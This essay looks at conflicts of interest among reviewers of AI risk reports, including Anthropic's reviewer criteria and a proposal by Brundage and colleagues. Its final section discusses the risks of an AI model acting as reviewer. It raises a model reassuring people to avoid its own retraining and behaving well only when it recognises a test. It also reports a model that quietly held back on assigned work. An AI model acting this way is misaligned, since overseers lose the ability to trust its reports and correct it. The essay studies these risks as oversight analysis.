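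Readers may not discount conflicted advice enough. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers, who had a better look, sent them written suggestions. Guessers earned more for accuracy. Some advisers earned more if the guess was accurate, and others if it was high. In half of the cases where the adviser gained from a high guess, the guesser learned how the adviser was paid.

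Advisers who gained from accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed one about $24. When the conflict was disclosed, the people guessing marked the advice down by about $3 more. But the advice had risen by $4, so disclosure left the guessers worse off and the advisers better off.

Cain and colleagues offer two explanations. Advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the other side to discount what they say. They may also feel entitled to exaggerate because anyone who follows the advice has been warned. A safety reviewer who begins by declaring $2 million of equity could similarly come to feel that the declaration has dealt with the problem.

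Later experiments show that the effect depends on how disclosure is arranged. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people who heard about a conflict from the adviser trusted the advice less but felt more pressure to follow it, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased if they heard about the conflict from someone else or could decide in private. An executive who meets the reviewer every week might feel this pressure, though readers of a published review would feel little of it.

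Having to disclose a conflict of interest can lead advisers to avoid it. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a payment that created a conflict. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict mostly avoided it and gave better advice. This is probably the best argument for making reviewers declare their interests, but it applies only to interests they can refuse. A reviewer can turn down a consulting fee, but can't so easily end a ten-year friendship or get rid of shares they aren't allowed to sell.

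The coin experiments also differed from real reviews in that the advisers were anonymous students who gave no reasons and had no reputation at stake. A reviewer who exaggerates in public under their own name risks more. Still, the experiments suggest that declarations should be precise enough to use. "The reviewer holds equity" could describe someone with $5,000 of shares or someone whose whole fortune depends on the company. A range, such as "between a quarter and a half of the reviewer's wealth", would tell readers much more with little loss of privacy.

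### Anthropic's criteria, clause by clause

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, sets criteria for choosing outside reviewers. The criteria exclude some candidates and place a check on who chooses the reviewers.

The ban on financial interests covers the reviewing organisation, the people who carry out the review and everyone above them in their chain of command. It sensibly includes managers, since a manager with shares could pressure a reviewer who has none. Other colleagues and the organisation's donors may own any amount of Anthropic stock, though donors' wishes could matter more than colleagues'. The ban covers only interests in Anthropic, so a reviewer could hold shares in a competitor or in the chipmaker that supplies both companies. It also leaves open whether an index fund with a small indirect stake counts.

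The ban on close personal relationships is narrow. Anthropic defines such relationships with "i.e." followed by family, romance and a shared home, which makes the list complete. With "e.g.", these would have been examples, and the ban might also have covered a best friend of twenty years. As written, it allows the reviewer to be a staff member's best friend or former housemate, an author's old professor, or someone who left the company last month and has sold their shares. The clause is broader than most in one respect, because it covers ties with anyone at Anthropic, including people who had nothing to do with the report.

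Anthropic says that reviewers should not be teams whose "revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on" the company and others like it. The word "entirely" makes this very weak, because an organisation that earned 95% of its income from AI companies would satisfy it. Anthropic gives this only as an example of a broader aim, to find reviewers with reasons to be candid. It could still reject such an organisation, but nothing obliges it to.

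The last safeguard is that Anthropic must consult its board and get its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the reviewer. Anthropic (2026) lists the trust's power to approve reviewers, and its right to request a review, among the changes made in April 2026. The trust's veto makes it harder for the company to pick a reviewer for being lenient. But the company still draws up the list, and if the trust sees only one name, it can only accept or reject it. The trust would have more control if it chose from several candidates or were told which ones the company had dropped.

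The policy also says that in a full outside review, reviewers must protect confidential information, but Anthropic will not otherwise restrict what they publish, including complaints about how it treated them. In October 2026, three months after this version took effect, METR had less freedom, because Anthropic could have vetoed its shorter review of the section on misalignment. The policy requires a full review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) argues that the trust, which did not ask for a full review in August, should at least do so next time.

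A reviewer's influence also depends on when the review happens. Under the policy, outside reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy have already approved it. A reviewer who can't delay anything can object more easily, but the objection achieves less. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and the trust finish theirs, which would give objections greater consequences for both the reviewer and the company.

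None of these criteria applies to internal reviewers. Every employee has a financial interest in the company, if only a salary, so applying the criteria literally would end internal review. Anthropic instead relies on having many readers. It shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. Until July it promised to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular clearance. Two hundred readers are likely to notice more than five readers would, and one of them may not care about money or promotion. But most of them own shares in the company, so their silence is much weaker evidence that the public version is adequate than the silence of 200 unconnected people would be.

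Anthropic could apply parts of its own criteria without excluding anyone. It could keep an author's partner or housemate off the internal review, ask the lead internal reviewer to take cash instead of new equity, and tell the board how much equity the other reviewers hold.

### How the AI auditing proposals compare

According to Brundage and colleagues, AEF-1, a set of standards recommended by the AI Evaluator Forum, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company, and bans payment that depends on the result. It also protects evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods, so that a company can't get a favorable verdict by asking an easy question. AEF-1 and Anthropic's policy would work better together than either does alone, because Anthropic's policy excludes some conflicts but doesn't ask reviewers to tell the public about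 those that remain.

Brundage and colleagues go further than both in most respects.

| Subject | Anthropic's policy | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in the company | None for reviewers or their superiors | None held directly by lead auditors; others disclose theirs |
| Income | No total dependence on AI companies | No material dependence on any one client |
| Past employment | No rule | Cooling-off periods, with narrow exceptions |
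| Choice of reviewer | The company, with the trust's approval | Standard terms that make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor |
| Public disclosure | No rule on reviewers' interests | Register of affiliations and financial stakes |
| Internal audit | No criteria | Not independent enough on its own |

They add that an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on the verdict may still worry about future work or access, and they wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. They would also keep auditing separate from consulting, because an auditor who helped design a safeguard would later have to judge it.

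The proposal has a conflict of interest, which it does not hide. Three of the people who wrote it work at METR, and others work at Apollo Research and Transluce. All three organisations evaluate AI models and would have more work if governments or customers began to demand audits. This may be a reason to look harder at the suggestion that private auditors, rather than government inspectors, should do most of the auditing, but it is no reason to reject the argument, which anyone can check against the history of financial auditing.

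### The shortage of reviewers without a stake

The proposal is deliberately looser on equity than Anthropic's policy. Brundage and colleagues note that many experts on the most advanced AI hold equity in the companies that build it. Excluding them all could leave too few auditors, but including them without safeguards would create obvious conflicts of interest. The proposal therefore bars the lead auditor from holding equity directly and requires everyone else to declare their holdings.

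Rules that each seem mild can together exclude most of a small field. Suppose 300 people could review a risk report well. Excluding the two fifths who work for AI companies leaves 180. If 30% of those own shares in the company under review and are also excluded, 126 remain. A ban on close ties might exclude a fifth of these, and a two-year cooling-off period a quarter of the rest, which leaves about 76. The true number would be higher because the same people would often fail several tests. Former employees, for example, are the most likely to have both shares and friends at the company. But most of those who pass already have jobs, and a review needs several of them at once.

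Limits on the share of income an auditor can earn from one client are hard to meet in AI because only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. In other fields, regulators often start to worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. If all its clients pay the same, a firm needs at least seven to stay below 15% and eleven to stay below 10%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of work.

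The shortage also means that the same organisation does several jobs. METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports and has staff in the company's offices. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, an American congressman, refers to another METR review, of security incidents involving Anthropic's models. According to thezvi, a METR staff member also tested Anthropic's internal system for monitoring its models and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about. This was useful work, but if a later risk report relies on that system, METR will be judging a safeguard that its own employee helped to improve. Accountants would call this a self-review threat, and Anthropic's criteria do not mention it.

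More training and money would enlarge the field over some years. Until then, it seems better to have the few reviewers without a stake give the verdicts, and to let people with shares or old friends at the company provide technical help under supervision. Applying strict rules to everyone would make the reviews independent, but the reviewers wouldn't know where to look for problems.

### A reviewer with no job, friends or shares

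Anthropic also had an instance of Claude Mythos 5 check the draft of its August 2026 risk report. The model could satisfy almost all of these rules. It had access to internal messages, documents and code, which few outside reviewers have had, and none of them could have read so much in 24 minutes.

The model disclosed its own conflict of interest, then called the section candid and largely faithful. The Next Web reports that it also made three criticisms. It said that one part of the draft was "more reassuring than the full record supports", and that the argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training that had failed repeatedly. It also criticized Anthropic for blacking out an entire incident when a less detailed account could have been published. It described that incident as among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models were behaving as intended. The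 model also disclosed that senior people had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. It published the report anyway, with the incident still hidden. An employee who wrote the same review might have worried about their next promotion, a concern that didn't apply to the model. The model's criticisms were also more specific than many that people make.

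But the rules in this section address what a reviewer stands to gain or lose, and an AI reviewer's problem may come from its training instead. Anthropic decided what the model learned, including what a sound argument about AI safety looks like. If that training left the model too ready to accept the company's reasoning, changing the consequences of its verdict would not change the verdict. The model would not count as dependent under the counterfactual test, but its approval would still be worth little, like that of the human reviewer who signs whatever trusted colleagues write.

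Anthropic has tested for one simple form of favouritism, which is whether its models give a transcript a better mark when told that Claude wrote it. According to a summary by hugobowne, in *Section 4b*, the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a 10-point scale. This is reassuring, but only to a degree, because marking a transcript is very different from judging whether the company that made you has been frank about its failures, and the reviewer was a later model than those tested.

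A more serious worry is that the reviewer might share the fault it is looking for. The report's question was whether Claude models have hidden dangerous tendencies. If they do, a Claude reviewer may have them too, and could have its own reasons to reassure people, such as avoiding retraining, which would make it dependent in the full sense. The same risk report describes a milder problem. As thezvi recounts, a Claude model working on an experiment about harmful training data was willing to improve known methods but held back from inventing new ones, and staff found out only three days later, when someone read its notebook. Its reluctance was arguably decent, but a reviewer that does less than people asked without telling them is still a poor check.

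AI reviewers have a great advantage over human reviewers, who give one verdict under one set of consequences, because people can run the counterfactual test on them. A company can give the same draft to a thousand fresh copies of a model, tell half of them that an objection will delay a release or lead to their retraining, tell the other half that their answer has no consequences, and compare how often they approve. It can also put a competitor's name on the draft for some copies. If 60% approve Anthropic's report and 45% approve the same text under a rival's name, the bias is 15 percentage points, and readers can allow for it. A capable model may recognise the test and behave well during it, so a small gap would be weaker evidence of impartiality than a large gap would be of bias.

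Because the review is easy to repeat, a company can also run it twenty times and publish the most favorable version. Someone outside the company should therefore write the instructions and keep a record of every run. Using another developer's model would help further, since it would be less likely to share Claude's faults, but Anthropic would have to let a competitor's system read its internal messages and code.
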